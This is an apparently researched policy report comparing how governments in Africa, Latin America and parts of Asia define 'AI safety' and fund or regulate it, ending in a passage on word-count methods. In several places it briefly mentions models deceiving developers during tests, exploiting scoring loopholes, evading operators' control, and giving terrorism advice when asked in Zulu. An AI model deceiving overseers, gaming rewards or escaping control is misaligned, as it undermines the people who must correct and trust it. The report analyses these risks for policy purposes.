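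Vietnam and Singapore both belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose leaders agreed in October 2025 to create an ASEAN AI Safety Network. In the opening of their declaration, members expressed an interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025). The network is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia* describes the network's job as helping members train people, prepare regulations and deal with misuse. "Safety" here largely means building governments' ability to handle AI, which makes sense for a group in which some members have few specialists.

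### Common aims and different powers

| | Main emphasis of "safety" | Where loss of control comes in | What officials can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Fairness, privacy, security and transparency as well as physical safety | Tests for AI agents, added in July 2026 | Cooperation from companies, without penalties under the AI Act |
| South Korea | Protection of life, body and property, and a basis for trust | Possible under the duties for high-performance AI | Risk management and reports from developers above the threshold |
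| Singapore | Testing and assurance | International research priorities | Little through the institute, which relies on agreements with companies |
| India | Trust, inclusion and harms seen in the country | One of six groups of risk in the guidelines | Whatever existing laws allow each sector's regulator |

All four governments present safety as a condition for using more AI, not as a reason to slow down. Japan's institute argues that its evaluations promote innovation, and South Korea put its safety duties into the same law as its support for the industry. This framing can help safety work get money from economic ministries. It also favours work on problems that put off customers, such as wrong answers and leaked data, over problems that may not put anyone off until much later, such as a model deceiving its developer during internal tests.

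Japan, Singapore and India are also interested in how models behave in languages other than English. British and American institutes could include such tests under their own definitions, but have less reason to prioritize them. The needs of each population explain this choice of tests better than the word "safety" does.

The four countries differ most clearly in what happens when a company does not want to cooperate. In South Korea, a developer whose model crosses the threshold and meets the other criteria has to manage its risks and report to the ministry. Japanese officials can ask the same developer for help, and Singaporean officials can offer it an agreement. Indian officials would first have to find the regulator responsible. Japan has the most detailed definition of AI safety of the four and tests for agents that depart from their goals, but South Korea attaches obligations to its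 shorter definition.

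## The wording in African strategies

In 2024 the African Union (AU) explained "safe and secure" AI only in terms of security, whereas Japan's institute treats security as one part of AI safety. African researchers have since argued for a much wider meaning that includes lost jobs, electronic waste and foreign control of data. Some of them also want African governments to have a say on loss of control over AI.

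### What the African Union means by "safe and secure"

Ministers meeting in Accra, Ghana, endorsed the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024. The strategy requires AI systems in Africa to be "safe and secure", which it defines as keeping out intruders, preventing leaks of data, and quickly finding and containing any breach of security. This definition concerns only attacks on AI, so a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose would meet it if it had not been hacked.

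The rest of the section on safety and security is much broader. It covers misinformation, fraud, illegal surveillance and online violence against women, which are mostly forms of misuse. It also covers physical dangers from generative AI in infrastructure and military systems. The drafters cited a British government paper for part of this list. They also warned that a military AI might wrongly predict a conflict, which could lead each side to raise its guard in response to the other. This would be a system risk because the AI would have malfunctioned.

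A separate list of risks includes bias, job losses, environmental damage and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The drafters classed bias and privacy as "system-level risks", which this report calls social harms.

The African Union's AI strategy mentions loss of control only outside its safety section. It cites a 2021 resolution by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which called on states to maintain human control over AI. It also asks the African Union Commission, the union's executive, to lead Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". African diplomats therefore have a mandate to discuss such risks, but the safety section doesn't assign anyone to study them.

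The African Union planned a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, an annual conference and an expert group on peace and security. It still had to raise money for its AI strategy. The centre would analyse risks to the digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. Its staff could study an AI agent that escapes its operators and damages a power grid, but the remit does not require them to.

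Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that the AU has since appointed an advisory group on AI, peace, security and governance. They welcome the strategy but find little in it on technical safety measures, and note that it depends on member states to turn it into enforceable rules.

### Kenya and Nigeria

In their digital masterplan for 2022–2032, Kenyan officials used "safety" in something close to the engineering sense. According to Segun and colleagues, they wanted assurance before wide deployment that AI systems would operate "safely, securely, and in a controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner". This describes protection from system risk, and the word "controlled" could also cover loss of control.

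Kenya's national AI strategy gives more attention to foreign companies. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), an essay on African AI policy, notes that the strategy identifies data colonialism, labour displacement and platform power as governance challenges. Critics use the term "data colonialism" for arrangements in which outsiders collect a country's data and keep the resulting knowledge or profit. Platform power is the influence of companies whose services people and governments cannot easily do without.

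A fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona shows what critics mean by data colonialism. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied the scans. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the African co-authors received credit for collecting images, but that no African institution designed the evaluation or carried out the analysis. The Barcelona researchers used a single consumer-grade graphics processor, so expensive hardware was not the barrier.

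Data colonialism and platform power are social harms, and the remedies include data laws, competition rules and domestic computing centres. In Britain such spending would look like industrial policy. But dependence on foreign suppliers also affects the risk from AI systems themselves, because a government that rents its AI from abroad may be unable to inspect the model or switch it off.

Nigeria's strategy contains a formal risk assessment framework and explicit categories of risk, according to Iluobe and Selvan. Officials using such a framework generally identify what could go wrong with each AI system, assign the problem to a category, judge how likely and how serious it is, and choose a response. They can assess how much harm a biased lending program could do without deciding whether it is a matter of "safety". But a danger outside the categories may not be assessed. Iluobe and Selvan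 found that the safety concerns in African strategies were overwhelmingly about problems such as disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. A Nigerian official could therefore apply the framework carefully and still pay little attention to loss of control.

The framework would have more effect if a regulator enforced it. *Epistemic exclusion of the hausa language in ai safety*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a charity worker in northern Nigeria, says that the strategy calls for a regulatory body and that a bill would create a National AI Regulatory Authority.

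### Egypt, Morocco and South Africa

Iluobe and Selvan rate Egypt's strategy as enthusiastic with little emphasis on safety, and Morocco's as cautious. Morocco's National Human Rights Council has promoted "Human Rights by Design", an approach meant to ensure that AI systems protect citizens from harm. Segun and colleagues count this as work on AI safety. In this sense, AI safety includes preventing harm from systems that work as intended and have not been hacked, such as a surveillance camera.

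Iluobe and Selvan also write that Morocco has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country. Yet they conclude that African strategies seem not to address concentrated power or the loss of human oversight. The two findings are consistent only if Morocco's warnings are mostly about other risks.

In 2024, South Africa published a policy framework for comment, with a provisional section on "Safety and Security". Segun and colleagues quote two of its proposals. The first, for "robust cybersecurity protocols to safeguard AI systems", concerns attacks on AI. The second, for "frameworks to identify and mitigate risks associated with AI", could cover any kind of risk.

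A full draft policy followed in April 2026, but the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it the same month because its reference list contained fictitious sources (SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026)). The news outlet News24 had found the fictitious sources, which ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributes to AI hallucination. The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June to allow what a minister called a "rework" of the policy (SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026)).

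South Africa's new draft AI policy is due before the cabinet by March 2027, months later than promised, and the public can comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). In late November, officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new text (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). Members of parliament were meanwhile considering a dedicated AI law. Until one of these texts is final, South Africa has no settled official meaning of AI safety that could direct money.

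### The case for a wide definition

Segun and colleagues, researchers and practitioners mostly based in Africa, define AI safety as a scientific field that deals with the "security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential risks" of frontier models. They treat AI security more narrowly, as protecting models, data and infrastructure from malicious interference, and using AI for cyberdefence. The AU's explanation of "safe and secure" would therefore cover only part of what they call safety.

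They argue for the wide definition partly because foreign powers and companies have repeatedly undermined African sovereignty, which in their view makes control over technology a safety matter. They also fear that influential governments will overlook economic effects that hit poorer countries hardest if those governments concentrate on the technical side of AI. Scott Timcke of the think tank Research ICT Africa, one of the co-authors, made the moral argument at a webinar on the paper: "AI safety without justice is just safety for some" (Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*).

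Segun and colleagues sort the risks into the three classes of the 2025 International AI Safety Report:

| Class | Examples from Africa | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Cameras that police could use to track activists, cloned voices in mobile money scams, armed groups that seize AI-enabled weapons | Misuse, attack on AI |
| Malfunction | Models that invent facts, diagnostic tools that stop during power cuts, loan software that disadvantages black women | System risk, social harm |
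| Systemic risk | Chatbots that replace call centre workers, data centres that use scarce water, electronic waste in Accra | Social harm |

The paper puts "loss of control" in a heading with militarisation, under malicious use. The examples are drones that kill civilians by accident, militants who might hijack military technology, and mercenaries who use AI without oversight. In most of these, people lose control of weapons to other people, not to an AI system, so counting the phrase alone would overstate how much the paper deals with losing control to AI.

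The definition also mentions only frontier models, but many of the examples involve older or simpler systems, such as facial recognition. Dropping the word "frontier" would not weaken the argument, but the field would then cover almost every harm connected with computers, and a ministry would still have to decide what to fund first.

Segun and colleagues measure capacity with the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries. Of the 41 African countries in it, 11 (26.8%) had some government or non-government activity on safety, accuracy and reliability. Only Kenya had evidence in all three areas surveyed: government frameworks, government actions and work outside government. The survey ended in November 2023, before the AU strategy and much of the national work, so the share may now be higher. A country could also qualify with a single activity, so the share is weak evidence of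 how many people do such work.

Existing laws are more common: 36 of the 54 African countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. Such laws do little about system risk, however. Segun and colleagues propose five steps:

- base AI policy on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to economic harm
- set up an African AI safety institute
- teach the public about AI and its risks
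- build an early warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- hold an annual AU forum on AI safety and security.

The institute would do the most to address system risk. Its staff would test models developed in Africa and seek access to enough computing power to evaluate frontier models too. The early warning system would mainly monitor for misuse, specifically fake content and organised manipulation of public opinion.

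### Why tests travel badly

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can pass its tests in one country and still cause severe harm in another. One of its examples is a $50 million plan by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, and the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal care.

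Staffing affects how many patients are put at risk by an AI tool's errors. Suppose the tool gives bad advice to 20 patients in every 1,000, and doctors catch nine in ten of the errors when they check its advice. If they check every case, two patients are at risk. If they have time to check only half the cases, 11 patients are at risk, because ten errors go unchecked and the doctors miss one. A laboratory that tested only the model would find no difference, because the model is equally accurate in both situations.

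AI companies' thresholds for catastrophe also fit smaller economies poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI define the gravest harms as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output, but about one and a half times Kenya's. Ireri and colleagues therefore propose an economic threshold of 5% of a country's output, which for Kenya would be $6.5 billion. An AI-assisted attack that cost Kenya $10 billion would be a national disaster but fall far below the companies' financial threshold.

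*UbuntuGuard* (2026) supports the general argument by showing that benchmarks centred on English overestimate how safe "guardian" models are in other languages. These models screen what users ask another model and what it answers. The paper tests them with a benchmark built from hostile questions by 155 experts in fields such as healthcare.

However, Ireri and colleagues do not think that Africa needs its own theory of misalignment, in which a model does not do what people intend. Developers everywhere use the same training methods and similar model designs. A model rewarded for a high score may exploit a loophole in the scoring, whether it runs in Lagos or London. African languages and working conditions can expose such faults because they differ from the training data, but they do not create a new kind of fault. If this is right, alignment research in London also protects people in Lagos,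 and tests there may uncover faults that matter in London too.

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, separates "model risks", such as deception or help with biological weapons, from "deployment risks", which depend on who uses a system and where. Liz Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, argues that safety institutes concentrate on model risks and miss harms from systems already in use, such as credit scores that shut out informal workers and welfare software that leaves people no way to appeal.

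Some of these harms call for different tests, and others for a regulator. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. A safety institute could look for this malfunction under its existing definition if it tested the right languages. Whether a credit score is fair depends on the bank, its customers and the law, so no laboratory test of the model would settle it. Orembo's description of the institutes fits Britain's better than Japan's or Singapore's, which have already led tests in languages other than English.

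### Kenya's place in the institute network

Kenya is the only African member of the international network of institutes. Adan and colleagues studied what each member did in the network's three published joint tests, held between November 2024 and July 2025. In the second test, Kenyan staff labelled the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform.

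Kenya's role grew in the third test, which examined AI agents. Its staff designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, all forms of misuse. But the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the tests. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but the Kenyan staff best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili had little control over it.

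Canada is far richer than Kenya but has no documented model runs either, so money alone does not explain this division of work. The records do not show whether either country wanted to do more. Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. Adan and colleagues now report that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no evidence that it has its own computing power. Without that, the team would struggle to repeat a test each time a company updates its model.

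### A say on loss of control and concentrated power

Iluobe and Selvan think African governments pay too little attention to what they call "structural" safety. By this they mean the concentration of AI-enabled power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. No single parliament can manage these risks, and contracts and infrastructure are hard to undo, so if governments wait, others may set the rules first.

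Iluobe and Selvan accept that pressing problems, such as shortages of clinics and electricity, explain much of the neglect. But they argue that dependence on foreign technology is already growing, and that large companies influence which problems governments regard as urgent. Their essay is weaker on what African governments could do. Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of global production of machine learning and large language models, and Kenya's experience suggests that a seat in an international body gives a country only limited influence.

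In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) describe safety as preventing harm from AI systems, and security as protecting those systems from misuse and attack, with a link to national defence. They want the Africa AI Council, a new body started by an alliance of 40 African countries, to convene a working group and then create a permanent regional task force to handle both. They warn that African leaders have paid more attention to bias than to other risks of advanced AI, which they think could include large-scale devastation or even human extinction.

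Dangerous AI capabilities could also come from Africa. At the webinar on the paper by Segun and colleagues, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI described prompting his own research agent to design toxic substances without safeguards. An African government that left such risks to the US and UK governments would have no one of its own to examine a system like his.

### The same few specialists

In Africa, the people who worry about everyday harms overlap with those who worry about loss of control. Cecil Abungu, a researcher at Cambridge, co-wrote Segun and colleagues' broad agenda, Ireri and colleagues' study of evaluations, and Wiaterek and colleagues' warning about advanced AI.

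Some work serves both concerns. Wiaterek and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on terrorism when users asked in Zulu. Testing for such failures improves how AI handles a neglected language and closes a route to misuse. Ireri and colleagues point out that a weak internet connection can stop a person from controlling an AI agent, and recommend designs that stay safe without constant supervision. Such designs would protect a clinic from an ordinary malfunction and make a more serious loss of control less likely.

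Other work competes for the same people. An audit of credit scoring needs a statistician, a lawyer and the bank's records. Testing whether a model deceives its operators takes machine learning engineers, computing power and close access to the model. An engineer who also speaks Kiswahili could work on either, but not full-time on both. Diplomats face a similar choice between pressing for African languages in international tests and pressing for limits on the most capable models.

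To save staff, Ireri and colleagues suggest that Western AI experts estimate what models can do, while African specialists in health, infrastructure or conflict estimate the damage. This makes sense for misalignment if its causes really are the same everywhere. But it would leave African governments dependent on foreign experts for the facts about loss of control, which is close to the division of work that Adan and colleagues criticise in the network. One or two African teams able to run frontier models themselves would reduce that dependence, but would mean fewer local audits.

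Segun and colleagues, Orembo, and Wiaterek and colleagues all want to pool scarce experts in a regional body. The wording of its charter could matter more than it would at a large institute, because each hire would take much of the staff budget. Under the AU's explanation of "safe and secure", the first recruits would probably be cybersecurity specialists. The wide definition would also justify hiring labour economists and environmental scientists. Neither wording would guarantee a post for someone who studies whether models resist human control, unless the charter named that risk or a donor paid for the work.

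## The wording in Latin American strategies

In Latin America, the Spanish word *seguridad* and the Portuguese *segurança* can mean safety, security or policing. A government could use AI *seguridad* to describe testing a medical chatbot, encrypting a database or buying face-recognition cameras.

### Three uses of one word

The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025), which sets out how to apply Peru's AI law (Law 31814), requires AI systems to be "fiables y seguros" ("reliable and safe"). This means they must work properly when people use them as intended, and limit the risks from misuse and "otras condiciones adversas" ("other adverse conditions"). The requirement is close to the OECD's principle on robustness, security and safety.

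Colombia's digital ministry, MinTIC, wrote its *Lineamientos de Seguridad y Privacidad de la Información* ("Guidelines on information security and privacy", 2025) for state bodies that use AI, and by "security" it meant protecting data and networks. Argentina's security ministry meant policing with AI when it set up a unit for "inteligencia artificial aplicada a la seguridad" ("artificial intelligence applied to security") in 2024.

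The neighbouring words usually show whether *seguridad* means safety or security. *Seguridad de la información* is information security, and *seguridad pública* is public security. But the Peruvian decree uses both senses in one sentence, which exempts AI for "defensa y seguridad nacional" (defence and national security) from the rules if it respects certain principles. One of those principles is *seguridad*, in the sense of safety.

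Andina's *Peru* (2026), an English report from the state news agency, describes the country's new AI strategy as organising public use of AI under criteria of "security, ethics, and digital transformation". The sense of "security" is less clear here, and "safety" might have been just as accurate.

The uses also overlap in practice. Peru requires public bodies to audit their AI systems for both vulnerabilities and *sesgos* (biases) under the heading of *seguridad digital* (digital security). British ministers, by contrast, removed bias from their institute's work when they renamed it the AI Security Institute.

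### Argentina's police unit

Patricia Bullrich, then Argentina's security minister, created the Unidad de Inteligencia Artificial Aplicada a la Seguridad on 26 July 2024. According to the Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024), the unit's mission is to use AI for the "prevención, detección, investigación y persecución del delito" ("prevention, detection, investigation and prosecution of crime"). It belongs to the ministry's cybercrime directorate and draws its members from the federal police and security forces.

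The resolution gives the unit eleven functions. Officers are to patrol social media and the dark web, watch security cameras in real time, build profiles of suspects, fly surveillance drones and look for signs of coming riots. They are also to "predecir futuros delitos" ("predict future crimes") from historical data. One function, detecting malicious software and phishing before an attack, is ordinary network security.

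None of the unit's functions involves checking whether the AI works. One is to identify wanted people by "reconocimiento fácil" ("easy recognition"), presumably a typo for "facial". Such software can pick out the wrong person, which would be a system risk, but the ministry set no minimum accuracy. It did require the unit to respect the constitution, existing law and an earlier set of guidelines on online policing. The text does not mention loss of control or frontier models.

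The ministry justified the unit by pointing to Britain, the United States, France, Singapore, India and other countries as pioneers. It cited them for using AI in face recognition, crime prediction and similar tasks, not for the AI safety institutes that several of them were setting up at the time. The ministry presented crime as the threat and AI as the remedy, so this is not securitisation of AI.

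According to La Nación's *Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich* (2024), Santiago González Bellengeri, the official in charge, said the aim was to improve procedures already in use. Critics saw a threat to civil liberties. That August, seven organisations, including Amnesty International Argentina and Access Now, asked the minister for information in CELS's *Solicitud de acceso a la información pública* (2024). In *Libertad vs. seguridad* ("Freedom versus security"), the criminal lawyer Marcelo Riquert compared the resolution with the list of AI practices that the EU bans.

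The ministry also declared that the measure "no implica erogación presupuestaria alguna" ("involves no budget expenditure"). Existing forces would supply the staff. A search for government bodies with "AI" and "security" in their names would find this one, although it does not test AI models and brought no new money when it began.

### Brazil's plan and its unfinished bill

Brazil's science ministry published a national AI plan for 2024–2028 in August 2024. The proposal *IA para o Bem de Todos* ("AI for the Good of All"), by the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia (2024), calls for advanced Portuguese language models trained on national data to strengthen "soberania em IA" ("sovereignty in AI"). The plan thus treats reducing dependence on foreign suppliers as a task for industry and science. Regulation and governance receive about R$103 million of some R$23 billion, less than 0.5%,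 according to the ministry's slides, *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*.

Brazil's main legal text is Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate approved in December 2024. Its official description bases the development and use of AI on the "centralidade da pessoa humana" ("centrality of the human person"). Vilela, a columnist, explains that the bill sorts systems into excessive, high, medium and low risk, and bans those with excessive risk. These include systems that "selecionam e atacam alvos sem intervenção humana" ("select and attack targets without human intervention") and systems that predict crimes. The Senate thus voted to ban at least some forms of crime prediction, which Argentina's ministry had listed that year as a function of its security unit.

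The ban on autonomous weapons only partly covers loss of control. It prohibits people from deliberately removing human control, but does not deal with a model that evades the control its operators want to keep. The Senate's text also requires developers of general-purpose AI to check for "risco sistêmico" ("systemic risk"), which it defines by the effect on fundamental rights.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), an alliance of digital rights groups, found that the bill's bans, as drafted, would allow a tool that could generate child sexual abuse material as long as nobody had created it for that purpose. The alliance argued that this removes the incentive to build strong safeguards, and proposed new wording. A ban based on purpose would do even less to prevent loss of control, since nobody builds a model in order to lose control of it. The EU's definition of "safety component" avoids this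 problem because it does not depend on purpose alone.

The Senate had already removed some provisions. Brasil de Fato reported that the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, deleted a passage at the opposition's request that made risks to information integrity, free expression and democracy a criterion for classifying a system as high-risk. He also cut an article on what developers had to do before putting a system on the market. The politicians argued over particular harms and duties, not over the word *segurança*.

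The Chamber of Deputies received the bill in March 2025, and a special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September (summarised in Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he had an agreement with the Senate (Lins (2026), *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later the vote was delayed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Companies still had to follow the electoral court's rules for AI in the campaign. The Chamber apparently had not voted on the bill by early December.

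Brazilian officials have encountered frontier models mainly as a threat to networks. In June 2026 Danielle Ayres, director of information security (*segurança da informação*) in the president's security office, discussed models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find weaknesses in software. Ayres said that Brazil was watching them closely but did not consider itself fragile (Lacombe, 2026, *Brasil não é Estado frágil diante de ameaças digitais*). The subject fits Ayres's job, and an official in that post would have less reason to ask whether a model obeys its developer.

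On 3 December 2026, Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva divided digital security between two ministries. *Lula redesenha o poder sobre a segurança digital* (Queiroz, 2026) describes a new Ministry of Public Security that takes over the federal police and the fight against cybercrime, while the Ministry of Justice keeps digital rights and gains the intelligence agency. Queiroz sees uncertainty about the future role of the data protection authority, ANPD, which would coordinate AI regulation under the Senate's bill. Neither ministry is responsible for testing advanced AI models.

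### Chile and Colombia

Chile updated its national AI policy in 2024, putting these questions under "Gobernanza y Ética" ("Governance and Ethics"), and began work on an AI bill that May. The government followed the EU AI Act in proposing four classes of risk, which are unacceptable, high, moderate and no evident risk. The science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, explained the classes by contrasting an algorithm meant to influence emotions with one that recommends music, as Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) reported. The Chamber of Deputies has since approved the bill and sent it to the Senate. CADE's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* describes the bill's aims as protecting fundamental rights, promoting innovation and ensuring ethical development.

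Chile also uses AI in policing. ICARE's *Proyecto de Ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a set of slides that presented the bill to a business audience, lists examples of public AI that include crime-alert cameras, a program that detects criminal networks and one that manages hospital waiting lists. The government counted these as achievements, but some could fall under the strictest parts of its own bill.

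In the Chilean debate, the most capable models appear as something the country has to import. CCS's *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), slides from the Santiago chamber of commerce, lists "modelos fundacionales" ("foundation models") with clouds and chips as infrastructure on which the region increasingly depends. The concern is national autonomy. In its critique of the bill, Centro de Políticas Públicas UC (2025), a university policy centre, considers dropping the risk categories and instead applying technical standards to how all models are built. Such standards could address system risk more directly than a list of uses, provided they were written to cover deception or resistance to shutdown.

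Colombia's national policy, CONPES 4144, dates from February 2025 and runs to 2030. Its general objective, as quoted in Universidad Externado's *Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2025), is to build capacity for research, development and the "aprovechamiento ético y sostenible" ("ethical and sustainable use") of AI. The objective mentions neither *seguridad* nor control. The policy includes a strand on reducing risks, but it starts from the problems of a skills shortage and the 36% of households without internet access.

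Colombian officials will therefore find more about what *seguridad* requires in the digital ministry's guidelines on information security than in the national policy. That could change if Congress passes an AI law. A group of academics and other interested parties sent comments on one bill in March 2026 (Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor, *Intervención ciudadana colectiva*, 2026).

### Peru has rules in force

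Peru's decree took effect on 22 January 2026, with deadlines staggered over several years (Osterling, *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026). Companies that use AI in health, education, justice, security or finance have had to comply since September, except the smallest, which have longer.

The decree bans some uses of AI, including mass surveillance without a legal basis, lethal autonomous systems in civilian life, and using personality profiles to predict that someone will commit a crime. But police may use real-time face recognition in preliminary investigations of many offences, from murder to illegal mining. High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and running power or water networks, are allowed under certain conditions.

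One condition relevant to loss of control requires that staff who supervise high-risk AI in fields such as health or finance be able to "detener, corregir o invalidar" ("stop, correct or override") its decisions. Another provision counts some dangerous uses as high-risk if human supervision would be especially complex. An engineer could use these rules to demand a working off switch for a hospital's AI system. The rules would do little about a frontier model that deceives its developer during training, because the risk classes depend on what people use AI for rather than what a model can do.

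The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, in the prime minister's office, supervises all this. It monitors banned and high-risk uses through the unit that runs the national digital security centre, and can request information and issue technical alerts. It passes suspected violations to other authorities, since the decree gives it no power to impose fines itself. Public bodies must assess the impact of high-risk systems beforehand, but for companies this is voluntary.

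As in Argentina, the government provided no extra money, and each public body has to pay for the work "sin demandar recursos adicionales al Tesoro Público" ("without requiring additional funds from the Treasury"). The narrow policing charter and the broad decree on rights and safety use *seguridad* in very different senses, but they had the same immediate effect on the budget.

| | Who is in charge | Loss of control or frontier models | Nearest thing to an AI safety institute |
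|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Science ministry for the plan; ANPD under the bill | General-purpose AI in the bill; frontier models as a cyber threat | A planned national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI |
| Chile | Science ministry; the data protection agency under the government's bill | Foundation models as a source of dependence | None |
| Colombia | The council that issued the policy; the digital ministry for security guidelines | Neither in the general objective | None |
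| Peru | Secretariat in the prime minister's office | Human power to stop high-risk systems; no class for frontier models | The digital security centre, which monitors uses but does not evaluate frontier models |
| Argentina (police unit) | Security ministry | Neither | None; the unit uses AI and does not test it |

No Latin American country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. The Brazilian centre is the closest the region has to such an institute. Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* lists it among the plan's measures, but its name suggests that it works more on explaining and auditing algorithms than on dangerous capabilities.

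### Rights in place of safety?

These texts might suggest that Latin American governments write about rights where others write about safety. The Peruvian decree is the best evidence because it has legal force. It defines a banned use as one that affects people's fundamental rights or well-being "de manera irreversible, significativa y negativa" ("irreversibly, significantly and negatively"). The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, starts from specific dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

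But the same decree contains the best evidence against the claim. It lists the protection of fundamental rights and *seguridad* as separate principles, and adds a third on human supervision, which includes the power to halt a system. The decree therefore covers both rights and safety, while Argentina's ministry wrote about neither, apart from formal references to the constitution and citizens' guarantees.

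The emphasis on rights also comes partly from abroad. Brookings' *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* finds bills in at least eight countries and a strong influence from the global north. Chile's government took its risk classes from the EU in 2024, a year before the EU published the Code that spells out loss of control. If Chile had borrowed from the EU later, it might have included loss of control too.

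The language of rights can also express concern about loss of control. A paper from the Universidad de Chile on safe AI warns: "Una IAG desalineada podría perseguir objetivos contrarios a los Derechos Humanos" ("A misaligned AGI could pursue goals contrary to human rights"). It also describes proposals for a global observatory and a UN convention on artificial general intelligence. The paper is not government policy, but a ministry could make the same argument in the vocabulary it already uses.

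Globethics (2026), an ethics foundation, extends the vocabulary to other issues in a position paper on the region. It asks for red lines on AI that violates human rights, "sin excepción por propósito o actor" ("without exception for purpose or actor"), which would close the gap in Brazil's bill and end Peru's exemption for defence. It also wants "seguridad desde el diseño" ("safety by design") to protect women and children from violence, and would count water and energy use when judging whether AI is trustworthy.

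Choosing a rights framework probably affects hiring most. Brazil's Senate and Chile's government both gave the central role to a data protection authority, whose staff can handle complaints about privacy and discrimination. Such an authority would need different staff, or help from a technical institute, to examine a frontier model.

### Two proposals for an institute

The Brazilian think tank CEBRI has proposed an "Instituto de Segurança e Oportunidades de IA". *Segurança* can mean either "safety" or "security", but CEBRI's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* translates it as "safety". The institute would be technical and advisory, with independent governance shared among several sectors. CEBRI studied the first institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere, then added "opportunities" because it wants AI governance to balance them against risks. The addition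 could win over economic ministries, but it would also give managers a reason to spend a small budget on promoting AI.

A second proposal prioritizes frontier AI. Gustavo Cardozo (2026), an architect who founded the think tank AIEONME in Jujuy, Argentina, in February 2026, writes of "seguridad de la IA de frontera" ("frontier AI safety"). The English version, AIEONME's *The Glasswing Trilogy*, calls for "a Latin American frontier-AI safety and evaluation institute", or LATAM-AISI. Governments would fund it through a "lithium-for-compute mechanism", using the region's lithium deposits as leverage to obtain the means to evaluate models. The plan would go through the UN's regional economic commission, the Organization of American States and the development bank CAF.

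The definition is clear, but the financing is speculative because lithium-producing countries would have to bargain together, and AIEONME is a new organisation that cannot make them. CEBRI's institute depends on only one government, and Brazil already has a national plan and a proposed centre to build on.

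## Studies that code or count the words across countries

Several groups of researchers have each applied one procedure to many documents, by counting words, coding texts by hand or scoring them with language models. Their conclusions are easier to check than those of a close reading, which can show what one government means by "safety" but depends on which passages the reader picks. Some of the conclusions, however, rest on very little text.

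### Which words occur near "safety"

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, by Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang, compares official texts of 2023–2025 from the EU, the United States and China, including the EU AI Act, a 2023 American executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Guo and Zhang looked for words that often appear near "safety" or *anquan*, on the theory that these words show what officials understand the term to mean.

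Their software moved a window 15 words wide along each text and recorded which words were inside it at the same time. It then gave each pair of words a score called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words share a window with how often they would do so by chance. Damani and Ghonge (2013), in *Appropriately Incorporating Statistical Significance in PMI*, give the general formula. Applied to windows, it is:

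NPMI = ln(N × B ÷ (S × R)) ÷ ln(N ÷ B)

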